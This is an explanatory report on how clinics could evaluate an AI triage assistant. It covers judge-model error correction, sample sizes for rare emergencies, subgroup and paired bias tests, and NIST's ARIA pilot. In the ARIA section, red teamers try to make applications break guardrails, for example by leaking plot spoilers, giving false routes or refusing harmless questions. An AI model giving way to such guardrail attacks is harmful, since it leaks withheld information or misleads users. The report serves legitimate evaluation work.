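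The clinics also can't assume that a judge will err on the side of caution. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a model judge gave lower scores than clinicians did for safety and triage quality, but in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), judges were more lenient than clinicians on a sample of 50 answers. There is no established pass mark. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) proposes thresholds for clinical judges but describes them as unvalidated starting points.

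### How a judge's errors change the failure rate

Suppose the clinics' judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the assistant gets 80 of 2,000 labels wrong. The judge flags 72 of those 80, plus 5% of the 1,920 correct labels, or another 96. The measured failure rate is therefore 8.4%, when the true rate is 4%. False alarms outnumber the real failures the judge catches because there are 24 times as many correct labels as wrong ones.

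Judges' errors also make real improvements look smaller. If the vendor halves the true failure rate to 2%, the judge's figure falls only from 8.4% to 6.7%. Collot and colleagues explain that the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, which is 0.85 here. Changing the judge can affect the measured improvement even more. Afrasyab tested an instruction telling models to withhold a firm diagnosis when information was missing. The rate of unsafe, overconfident answers fell by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge and by 13.1 points according to another that marked the same answers.

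Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an older formula from medical screening to undo the bias. For failures, it is:

> true failure rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The clinics' figures give a corrected failure rate of (8.4% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 4%. The accuracy of this result depends on the accuracy of the estimates used. If the clinics measured the false-alarm rate on 200 correct labels, its 95% margin would be about three percentage points either way. A false-alarm rate of 2% would put the true failure rate at 7.3%, and one of 8% would put it at 0.5%.

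Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates are the same on the sample that nurses have checked as on the one they haven't. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that these rates can differ between the models under test. On one set of biology questions, judges marked one model's answers much more accurately than another's. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates could make the better model appear worse, with high statistical confidence. If the vendor replaces the assistant's model in June, the clinics will have to check the judge again on the new model's labels.

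Since nurses have to label messages anyway, they could estimate the failure rate without a judge. If they labelled 400 random messages and found 4% of the labels wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.9 percentage points. If they used the same 400 messages to calibrate the judge and then ran it on unlimited traffic, the margin would be about 2.6 points. Lee and colleagues made the same comparison for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers. Human labels alone gave the more precise estimate every time, but using a judge was more precise on an easier benchmark.

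A judge like this would be more useful for finding failures than for counting them. It flags 168 messages a day, which a nurse could read in under an hour, while reading all 2,000 would take 11 hours. About 43% of the flags would be real failures, and that share would be lower if failures were rarer. If 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of warnings from the best judge in Ghafouri's study would point to actual errors.

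### Running the same test again

A language model can label the same message differently on different days, so passing a scenario once is weak evidence of reliability. If runs are independent, an assistant that mislabels the message about the tablets one time in ten has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of passing eight runs out of eight. The clinics would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

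Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this kind of variation at Princeton University. They took four aspects of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into 12 measures for AI agents:

| Aspect | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
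| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The team measured consistency of outcome by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome is the same every time. An assistant that always missed emergencies would therefore score 1, so the measure makes sense only alongside an accuracy figure. The team kept safety out of its overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

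The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 GAIA tasks involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, with randomness set to zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also reworded each task five ways and made tools fail at random 20% of the time.

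Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks that they had solved on another run, even with randomness set to zero. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the instructions. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

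Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate than earlier models' was, but on GAIA it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If an assistant reported 90% confidence in every label and was right 90% of the time, its confidence would match its success rate exactly, but the nurses couldn't use it to choose which labels to double-check.

The evidence is limited because the researchers used only two benchmarks, ran each with only one set of supporting software, and had a model judge safety. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors, though the stronger models on Humanity's First Exam also did noticeably worse when they had to be right every time.

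*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission from Princeton researchers, points out that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Suppose two assistants each pass 90% of runs on 50 scenarios. If one always fails the same five, the clinics can send those kinds of messages straight to a nurse. If the other fails a different five each time, the clinics can't predict which messages need a nurse. Both assistants would have the same average, so the clinics should report results for each scenario. When a failure could kill someone, they might reasonably count a scenario as failed if any run fails.

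### How many emergencies are enough

Suppose the vendor corrects the assistant, and the clinics test it on five new days of messages. Senior nurses find 300 emergencies in those messages, and the assistant has caught every one. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because an assistant that occasionally misses emergencies could catch all 300 by chance.

If the miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. When the tests find no misses, the usual 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n for small rates. With 300 emergencies, the upper bound is about 1%, since an assistant that missed 1% of emergencies would miss none of the 300 only about 5% of the time.

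A miss rate of 1% would still mean about four missed emergencies a week in this network. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the clinics would need 3,000 emergencies without a miss, which is 50 days of traffic. The bound also applies to the sample as a whole. Only about 45 of the 300 emergencies would come from second-language patients, too few to support the same claim about them.

Requiring a perfect result can also lead the clinics to reject a good product. An assistant with a true miss rate of 0.2% would have a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 300 emergencies and being rejected. If the clinics tested about 474 emergencies, they could allow one miss and still support the same 1% bound, and this assistant would pass about three times in four. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends calculations like this one, called power analysis, for choosing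 the number of test items.

The clinics must make that choice before they see the results. If they tested 300 emergencies, found a miss, had the vendor fix it and ran the same 300 again, a clean result would mostly show that the vendor had fixed that message. The network's guidance calls for using separate data to tune a system and to run the final test, and describes mixing them as one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

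The 3/n rule also requires independent tests. The clinics could easily write 300 versions of the message about the tablets by changing the drug, the patient's age and the day of the week. An assistant that recognises "my chest is heavy" in one version will probably recognise it in nearly all of them, so 300 passes would be only slightly better evidence than one.

If tests come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of r, the effective number of tests is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. Suppose the clinics write 30 different messages with ten variants each, and the correlation is 0.8. The divisor is 8.2, so the 300 tests provide about as much information as 37 independent ones. If none of them failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 8%.

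Variants and repeated runs of one message are still useful for finding out what causes a failure, as long as the clinics don't count them as separate evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute notes that analysts often overlook this grouping in evaluation data. Ghafouri kept all the runs from one task together when calculating margins of error, so the margins were based on 162 tasks instead of several hundred runs. Real messages can form groups too, for example when one patient writes four times in a day.

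### Accuracy on these items and on others like them

In February 2026, NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report on the statistics of benchmark scores. The report distinguishes two things that one accuracy figure can mean: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those.

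Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and gets the same 90 right every time. Its benchmark accuracy, meaning its accuracy on those 100 questions, is 90% with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on all questions of that kind, is also about 90%, but with a margin of about six points, because another 100 questions might have been harder or easier. More runs of the same questions wouldn't reduce that margin. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, evaluators often give a single figure without saying which of the two they mean. The usual formula for the margin, based on the spread of scores across questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy.

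Keller and colleagues propose a generalized linear mixed model, a technique that other fields already use for grouped data. In its simplest form, the chance p of a right answer depends on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty:

> log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The method estimates an ability for each language model and treats question difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions. This lets it separate variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. According to Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, defence testers use similar statistical models for exercises lasting a few days, because results from the same day tend to be alike.

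The NIST team applied the method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave similar accuracy estimates to simpler methods, with narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population of questions. A buyer who chose the higher-scoring model in such a pair would have little reason to expect it to do better on new questions.

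The method also gives information about the questions. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a subset of the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, while their results on the same argument question varied more from run to run. A tester with a limited budget should therefore spend it on new questions when testing with tables, while repeated runs would be more useful for the arguments.

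Mixed models need more assumptions than a simple average, although NIST says they also provide ways to check some of those assumptions. No statistical method can make an unrepresentative set of questions representative. The clinics' nurses chose scenarios because they looked dangerous, so the "similar" items a result would generalise to are other dangerous-looking scenarios, and most of the clinics' traffic doesn't look dangerous.

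### From the suite's failure rate to the clinics' own

To estimate failures in daily use, the clinics have to weight each type of message by how often it arrives. Suppose they divide their traffic into three types and measure how often the corrected assistant mislabels messages of each type.

| Type of message | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Messages a day | Wrong labels a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
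| One simple request | 90% | 1% | 1,800 | 18 |
| Several requests | 9% | 10% | 180 | 18 |
| Long pasted text | 1% | 40% | 20 | 8 |

The expected failure rate in production is 0.9 × 1% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 40%, which is 2.2%, or 44 wrong labels a day. If the suite has the same number of scenarios of each type, its failure rate is the plain average of the three rates, 17%.

The 2.2% production rate is the figure to use for estimating how many corrections nurses will have to make. The suite's 17% rate would badly mislead anyone planning staffing, but it is useful for comparing versions of the assistant on difficult input. If the vendor cuts failures on long pasted text from 40% to 10%, the suite's rate falls from 17% to 7%, while the production rate falls only from 2.2% to 1.9%. A team that watched only the production rate could easily miss the improvement, or miss its reversal in a later version.

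The weighted figure depends on the shares, which the clinics also have to estimate. If they sorted 500 random messages and found five with long pasted text, the true share could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.3%. Each percentage point of traffic that moves from simple requests to pasted text adds 0.39 points to the production rate, so the estimate would range from about 1.9% to 2.7%. The shares can also change after the test. If the pharmacy's website adds a "copy my medicines" button and pasted text rises to 5% of traffic, replacing only simple requests, the production rate rises to about 3.8% without any change in the assistant. A message type that nobody listed, such as messages dictated to a phone, has no weight, so the estimate leaves out its failures.

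To estimate the share of emergencies missed, the clinics would have to measure each message type's failure rate on emergencies alone, then weight it by that type's share of the 60 daily emergencies. Shares of all messages would be the wrong weights, even if they were accurate, because some types may be more common among emergencies. Patients with long medicine lists are often seriously ill, so pasted text might make up 1% of messages but 10% of emergencies.

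## Measuring performance for subgroups

The corrected assistant caught all 300 emergencies in the clinics' five-day test. Only about 45 of them came from second-language patients, whose emergencies the earlier version had mostly missed. The clinics need a different sample to find out whether the correction worked for these patients. They also have to decide which other groups to check.

### Choosing the groups

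The same mistake harms some people more than others. A patient whose message goes unread for an hour may phone the clinic, but one who is deaf or speaks little of the receptionist's language may not be able to. The clinics should measure the assistant's performance for such groups separately, even if they have no reason to think it does worse on them.

Gaps in the training data are another reason to test a group separately. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rate how urgently children in an emergency department need care. To focus on routine triage, they left out cases in which mental health was the main problem and most cases in the most urgent category. A hospital that used this model would need to test it separately on psychiatric emergencies, since the training data contained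 few of them.

The clinics could also group messages by site, by medical condition, or by whether they were typed on a phone or a computer. A group that seems specific enough may still combine messages that differ in important ways. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied WhatsApp messages to a maternal health charity in India and found that more than four in five Hindi messages were in Latin letters. Most benchmarks for Indian languages use the native script, so a good score for "Hindi" would be little evidence that a system handles most of these women's messages well.

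### Getting enough second-language emergencies

The system missed none of the 45 emergencies among second-language patients, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 7% on its miss rate for this group, which could still mean four missed emergencies a week.

To bring the bound down to 1%, the clinics need about 300 second-language emergencies without a miss. A random sample would have to contain 2,000 emergencies to include that many. At 60 emergencies a day, collecting the sample would take 34 days, and nurses would spend 378 hours labelling all 68,000 messages at 20 seconds each.

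The clinics can avoid most of that work by oversampling second-language messages. They take every second-language message from the past 34 days but first-language messages from only five of those days. This sample contains 18,700 messages, takes 104 hours to label, and yields about 300 second-language and 255 first-language emergencies.

Second-language patients make up more than half of the emergencies in this sample, compared with 15% in real traffic, so the clinics have to weight the results, as they do for message types. If the assistant misses 30 of the 300 second-language emergencies (10%) and five of the other 255 (2%), its miss rate is 6.3% in the sample but 3.2% after weighting.

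### Small groups and many comparisons

Once the clinics have results by language, someone will want them broken down by language, age and site together. Two language groups, four age bands and five sites make 40 groups. The original 45 second-language emergencies would be spread over 20 of these, with about two in each. If the assistant missed one in five emergencies on average, it would have a 64% chance of catching both emergencies in a group of two. The group's measured miss rate would be 0% if it caught both and 50% if it missed one, and two cases are too few to act on either figure.

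Even with larger samples, testing many groups can produce false alarms. Suppose the assistant works equally well for all 40 groups, and the clinics test each one for a difference at the usual 5% level. They should expect two false alarms, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so a difference would have to be significant at the 0.125% level to count. That prevents most false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real problem in a small group.

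The clinics could name a few groups in advance, such as the two language groups and patients over 75, and collect enough emergency cases from each to support a firm claim about that group. They can still look at the other combinations, as long as they treat any finding there as a reason to collect more data.

### Searching for groups nobody named

Programs can search for groups that nobody at the clinics would think to list, such as messages from patients over 75 that include a pasted medicine list. Researchers call these groups slices. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) defines slice discovery as finding coherent groups of examples that a model tends to get wrong.

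*CASPER* (2026) describes two ways an early tool, Slice Finder, does this. The first is to train a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the messages by whichever feature best separates failures from successes. It might split first on pasted text and then on the patient's age. The resulting groups are easy to read but can't overlap. The second is to work through combinations of features, test each for statistical significance, and drop unpromising branches. This covers more possibilities, including overlapping groups.

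A search like this will nearly always find groups with high error rates. Suppose the assistant mislabels 4% of messages of every kind, and the program checks 500 groups of 40 messages. By chance alone, about ten groups will contain at least five errors, an error rate of 12.5% or more. The program would report these first, and each would probably look plausible to someone trying to explain it.

The clinics should therefore search one month's messages, write down a definition of each suspicious group, and measure each group on messages from another month. Groups that stood out by chance will fall back to about 4%. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) similarly treats the groups these tools find as candidates, to be used only if the step that proposes groups from the results stays separate from the step that validates them.

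The description of a group also needs checking. Many tools return a set of examples, and a person has to say what they have in common. A nurse might label a set "messages about children" when the assistant actually does worse on messages that mention two patients. According to *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), most earlier studies in which people judged these tools did not confirm that the model did worse on the groups those people described.

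### Changing only the wording or the identity

Measuring a gap between groups, even accurately, doesn't identify its cause. Second-language patients, for example, may have different illnesses or wait longer before they write. A paired test can help find the cause. This is an invariance check in which the tester changes only the wording or the stated identity, so each message serves as its own comparison.

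Suppose the clinics rewrite 200 emergency messages from second-language patients in fluent prose, and nurses confirm that the symptoms are the same. The assistant gets both versions right in 170 pairs, both wrong in six, only the fluent version right in 20, and only the original right in four. Only the 24 pairs with different results help show whether wording affects the assistant. If it had no effect, those pairs should split roughly evenly, and a split as uneven as 20 to four would occur by chance about once in 650 tests.

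*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of this kind on about 200 patient messages. The researchers made nine changes that shouldn't affect treatment, such as swapping the patient's gender, adding typos or extra spaces, and making the tone more uncertain or more dramatic. Four language models, including GPT-4, answered each version, and the researchers recorded whether each answer recommended managing at home, visiting a clinician or having tests. They also ran the original messages repeatedly to separate the effect of the changes from ordinary randomness.

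On average, the changes altered advice on managing at home about seven percentage points more often than rerunning the original did. Dramatic language altered it 13 points more often. Models also became about four points more likely to tell patients to stay at home when clinicians had judged they needed more care, although overall accuracy barely changed. Extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for female than for male patients.

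The four models are now old. The smallest, Llama-3-8B, made the gender and tone changes and also classified the answers. The researchers checked its work by hand, but a dramatic rewrite could still make a symptom sound different.

More recent models also respond to things that should be irrelevant. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same headache, blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times in each. The model recommended an emergency room in 30% of runs in both English and Arabic and in none in Japanese or Hindi, although it rated the symptoms about equally severe. When Wong translated the Japanese prompt back into English, the rate was similar to the original English rate, so poor translation wasn't the cause. The model seems to have inferred the patient's country from the language. Stating that the patient was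 in the United States raised the rate for prompts in other languages by up to 77 percentage points, while placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo lowered the English rate from 30% to 7%.

Wong tested a single set of symptoms, so the percentages are weak evidence about other illnesses. The suspected cause is still useful to the clinics because they could easily address it by telling the assistant where their patients are.

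Aljohani and colleagues show which checks a paired test needs. They took 352 real cases from a children's emergency department and added one phrase to each, such as "requires interpreter at triage" or "uninsured". They instructed the models to ignore such details. They first ran ten models five times on each unchanged case. They excluded one model because it gave the same answer all five times on fewer than 4% of the cases, so any change in its answers could have been noise.

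Their results also show why a tester should compare two phrases with each other. Adding that the family spoke English made one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rate 14% of cases as less urgent than it had with no phrase. Adding that the family needed an interpreter made it rate 9% as less urgent and 17% as more urgent. Someone who had tested only the interpreter phrase would have attributed some changes to the need for an interpreter when almost any added phrase might have caused them.

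The version the researchers trained kept its urgency rating in about 95% of cases when they added a demographic phrase, while a larger medical model did so in 28%. A model that ignored every addition would score 100% on this test, so the researchers also added symptoms that should affect the rating. When they wrote that the child was having a seizure, their version raised the urgency in all 352 cases. It also did well on a second set of 245 handbook cases, but its training data included 245 handbook-style cases, so that test may not have been independent.

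Paired tests also make it easier to study small groups defined by more than one trait. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, wrote 12 versions of each emergency case, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups, for a total of 2,280 versions. Every patient appears in every group, so no group is small in the test. They found that differences by sex were larger in some racial groups than in others, which separate tests of sex and race could have missed.

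Testers can also give the same pairs to people. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students and four models made treatment decisions on 800 versions of clinical cases, and no student saw two versions of the same case. Changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students, but summaries written by AI affected the students more. The clinics have a reason to test their nurses this way. If the nurses rate messages written in a second language as less urgent, their labels are a flawed standard, and an assistant that copied them would appear to have no gap.

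The clinics need the oversampled messages to learn how many emergencies the assistant misses and the paired messages to learn why. A paired test can't replace the oversampled one, because real second-language messages differ from fluent ones in many ways at once.

### Which group looks worse served

The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. Suppose the assistant states how likely each message is to be an emergency and flags the likelier ones, with these results:

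| Measure | First-language patients | Second-language patients | Worse served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sorted correctly | 97% | 92% | Second |
| Emergencies missed | 5% | 2% | First |
| Other messages wrongly flagged | 3% | 8% | Second |
| Actual emergencies among messages given a 10% chance | 20% | 10% | First |

The last row measures calibration, or whether stated probabilities match what happens. For first-language patients, the assistant understates the danger by half. A vendor could use this table to support either conclusion, so the clinics should choose their main measure before the test. Missed emergencies are the obvious choice, with a limit on false alarms.

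Khullar and colleagues' results contain a reversal like this. They had people label 3,153 messages in seven languages as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. GPT-4o's combined score across the three labels was higher for native script (78.5) than for Latin letters (75.9), but it found a larger share of the emergencies written in Latin letters (64%) than in native script (61%). The gaps are small, and chance may explain part of them.

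On average, the four best models found a slightly larger share of emergencies in native-script messages (67%) than in messages written in Latin letters (65%). But they also classified more of the native-script emergencies as not urgent (21% against 15%), because they more often called the Latin-letter messages too vague. Women who write in Latin letters may be safer if a nurse promptly reads every vague message, but they may not be if the system replies by asking for more detail.

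The same study shows that a fix can improve one measure while worsening another. The researchers had GPT-4o convert messages to clean native script and reason about them before choosing a label. For messages in Latin letters, the overall score rose from 75.9 to 77.7, but the share of emergencies found fell from 64% to 52%. Applying the extra step only to messages the model had called too vague raised both figures, to 82.5 and 69%.

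When emergencies are more common in one group than another, a system that makes errors cannot perform equally for both groups on every measure. Suppose 3% of messages at one clinic and 6% at another are emergencies, and the assistant misses 5% of emergencies and wrongly flags 3% of other messages at both clinics. Then 49% of flagged messages are real emergencies at the first clinic, compared with 67% at the second. To make flags equally reliable at both clinics, the vendor would have to make the error rates differ between them.

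### When the cases themselves differ

Suppose the assistant misses 2% of clearly written emergencies and 20% of vague ones, regardless of who writes them. If 10% of emergency messages from patients writing in their first language are vague, and 30% of those from patients writing in a second language, it will miss 3.8% of the first group's emergencies and 7.4% of the second's. The vendor could fairly say that the assistant treats equally vague messages alike, but the second-language patients could fairly answer that their messages are vague because they are writing in a second language, and that they still wait longer.

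The clinics should report both comparisons. The one adjusted for vagueness shows that the vendor should work on vague messages, and the unadjusted one shows who is at risk until that work is done. If the clinics reported only the adjusted comparison, their records would omit a real danger.

Paired tests are open to a similar dispute over which details are irrelevant. Lee, Shang and colleagues assume that triage shouldn't vary with sex or race. They acknowledge that sex in particular can justify a different decision, but the triage guidelines they follow contain no rules based on either. Aljohani and colleagues treat race, language and insurance as irrelevant but leave open whether arrival by ambulance or concern about safety at home should change the rating. A clinician has to make these judgements before the test, or the testers may count medically justified differences as bias.

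A higher rating does not always benefit the patient. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study in which Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models sent patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often than they sent comparison patients with the same symptoms.

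### Collecting data about groups

The clinics can't measure a gap between groups without knowing which group each patient belongs to. Some patients will reasonably object to sharing more personal information, especially about ethnicity or disability, because it could leak or be used against them. The law may also restrict collection. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation permits organisations to process data revealing ethnic origin only on listed grounds. US credit rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants their race, to keep it out of lending decisions, but require the question for many home loans so that regulators can look for discrimination.

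The clinics can avoid much of this difficulty for language. Many patient records already include a preferred language, and nurses can note the language group of each message in the test sample without adding anything to the patient's record. The clinics should keep those notes away from the assistant and avoid publishing results for tiny groups, because a colleague could recognise, for example, the only patient over 75 at a small site. Paired tests with invented identities need no data about which groups real patients belong to.

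### The dispute over federal guidance

How much subgroup testing US federal guidance should ask for is both a political and a technical question. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil-society groups responded to NIST's draft AI 800-2 in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA had tried out the draft by testing whether language models steer home buyers by race. It concluded that evaluators make the most important decisions at the start, when they define what to measure, and that even a well-run evaluation can miss the worst harms if its objectives leave out civil rights.

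The letter asks NIST to recommend two kinds of test for systems in high-stakes fields, including healthcare. A test for disparate treatment uses paired inputs, identical except for a legally protected characteristic, and checks whether the outputs differ. A test for disparate impact checks for unequal outcomes between groups, as the clinics' oversampled test does. The letter also asks for results broken down by characteristics such as race, national origin, sex and disability.

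The administration is worried about a different kind of bias. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the White House plan, puts the instruction to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in a section on free speech and American values. The plan says that AI the government buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas" and be free from "top-down ideological bias". In these passages, bias means a slant that developers deliberately put into a system. The plan also supports evaluation and calls for NIST to help federal agencies test AI systems for their own missions and "for compliance with existing law".

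The two positions conflict more over disparate impact than over paired tests. An assistant that rated the same chest pain differently by race would be hard to defend as objective. Unequal outcomes are more contentious because they can come from real differences between cases. Someone who shares the plan's concern could object that pressure to equalise outcomes would push developers to distort accurate outputs. The civil-society groups would answer that a system can harm a group without anyone intending it, and that evaluators often won't look for such harm unless they are told to.

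The objection is a good reason not to treat every gap as proof of discrimination, but gaps still need to be measured. Without first counting missed emergencies by group, the clinics couldn't have told whether the assistant missed second-language speakers' emergencies because their messages were vague or because it mishandled clear ones.

Neither document determines what a private clinic must do. Even if NIST adopted the letter's proposals, its guidance would still be voluntary. The law firm Seyfarth says the executive order that accompanied the plan, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", has a fairly narrow immediate reach because it concerns what federal agencies buy. Clinics may see the practical effect when they negotiate with a vendor. If NIST's guidance listed subgroup results as a normal part of an evaluation, clinics could cite it in the contract. Otherwise, they will have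 to write the requirement themselves.

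## Testing with fixed prompts, adversarial testers and ordinary users

Nearly all of the clinics' tests so far have used messages written or collected beforehand. These tests show how the assistant labels a message, but they can't show what a patient could trick it into doing or how nurses behave once they rely on its labels. To find out, the clinics need some people to try to break the system and others to use it normally.

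NIST combined all three kinds of test in ARIA 0.1, the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot is useful to a deployer mainly because the three kinds of test gave different results for the same application.

### Three ways to test one application

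Each application performed one of three tasks, and each task stood in for a more serious risk.

| Task | What the application should do | Risk it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Leaking private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Respect a person's diet and preferences | Harmful bias and other faults of personalisation |
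| Pathfinder | Give accurate travel information | Stating falsehoods confidently |

The stand-ins keep the tests safe, since a tester who extracts the ending of a sitcom hurts nobody, but they also weaken the conclusions. An application that protects plot twists could still leak a patient's record, because the record sits in a database with its own access rules.

In what NIST calls model testing, an engineer runs a fixed list of prompts through the whole application rather than the model alone. The lists were short, with three prompts about the series *Friends*, eight about a Fourth of July barbecue and five about a weekend trip to Baltimore.

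In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. NIST (2025) told its red teamers to break each application's guardrails, the rules about what it may share and what it must withhold. In TV Spoilers, they could succeed by getting the application to reveal a twist or to withhold something harmless, such as which other shows an actor has been in. Counting both is sensible because an application that refused every question would never leak anything but would be useless. In Pathfinder, red teamers tried to get false travel advice, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu.

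Field testers, who weren't asked to attack the application, started with a conversation on any topic. They then used the application to learn about a show or plan a meal or trip according to their own preferences, and stopped when they felt they had what they needed.

Afterwards, field testers rated the information on seven-point scales, such as inaccurate to accurate, and said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort the attacks took and whether a violation was obvious when it happened.

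Seven annotators then made 1,582 annotations across 508 dialogues. They judged whether the application had broken a guardrail, how useful and relevant its answers were, how the conversation went, and whether its style seemed confident or persuasive. They couldn't decide whether it had broken a guardrail in 111 (15%) of the 741 cases where the question applied. Some of this uncertainty is probably unavoidable, because whether a plot detail is a spoiler depends on how much of the series the user has watched, and the user may not have said.

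### How CoRIx turns the answers into a score

NIST combines all of this in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), a tree of scores from 0 to 10 in which a higher score means more risk. The published examples cover three of the seven applications. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST calculates the scores. Application A, a travel planner, illustrates the steps.

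NIST first converts every questionnaire answer and annotation to a 0–10 scale. If a field tester rates the application 6 out of 7 for helpfulness, the rating becomes 1.67, one step above no risk. NIST then combines the answers to each item. In model testing, application A scored 0 for not operating as claimed, 0 for not addressing the query and 0 for out-of-date information. It scored 3.00 for guardrail violations and 0.62 for user dissatisfaction as judged by annotators, which gives an average of 0.72 across the five items.

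Red teaming and field testing each have two branches, one for annotators and one for testers. For application A's red teaming, the annotators' items average 3.52 and the testers' items average 2.24, so the score for that level is their mean, 2.88. NIST takes the highest score among the three levels as the overall score.

| | A: Pathfinder | B: TV Spoilers | C: Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model testing** | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
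| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| **Red teaming** | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| **Field testing** | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Overall** | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns that comparing the columns is not meaningful, because each application did a different task. The scores also have no margins of error. The table therefore does not show that application A is safer than application C.

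Taking the highest score is cautious because good results at two levels can't offset a bad one at the third. It also makes the overall score sensitive to chance. If an application's true score were 3 at every level and each measurement had a typical error of one point, the highest of the three measured scores would average about 3.8.

### Why the levels disagreed

Application A looked worst in red teaming. Testers had found almost nothing wrong with the fixed prompts, but those included only the kind of question a cooperative traveller would ask. Red teamers could change their approach after each answer, and annotators scored guardrail violations in those sessions at 3.87. That score doesn't estimate how often an ordinary traveller would get bad advice, because the red teamers were trying to get it.

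Application C looked worst in model testing, where annotators gave it 9.00 for not operating as claimed. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: users missed problems that annotators caught, the model handled single automated prompts badly, or the prompts were unlike real requests for meal plans. The last two are plausible because several of the prompts read like replies in the middle of a conversation, with openings such as "Actually, this is what I meant."

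Some evidence also suggests that users missed problems. In application C's field tests, annotators scored out-of-date information at 5.12, while the testers' own score for inaccuracy was 2.03. The two items aren't identical, but the gap is plausible because someone planning dinner has little reason to check whether a claim about an ingredient is still true.

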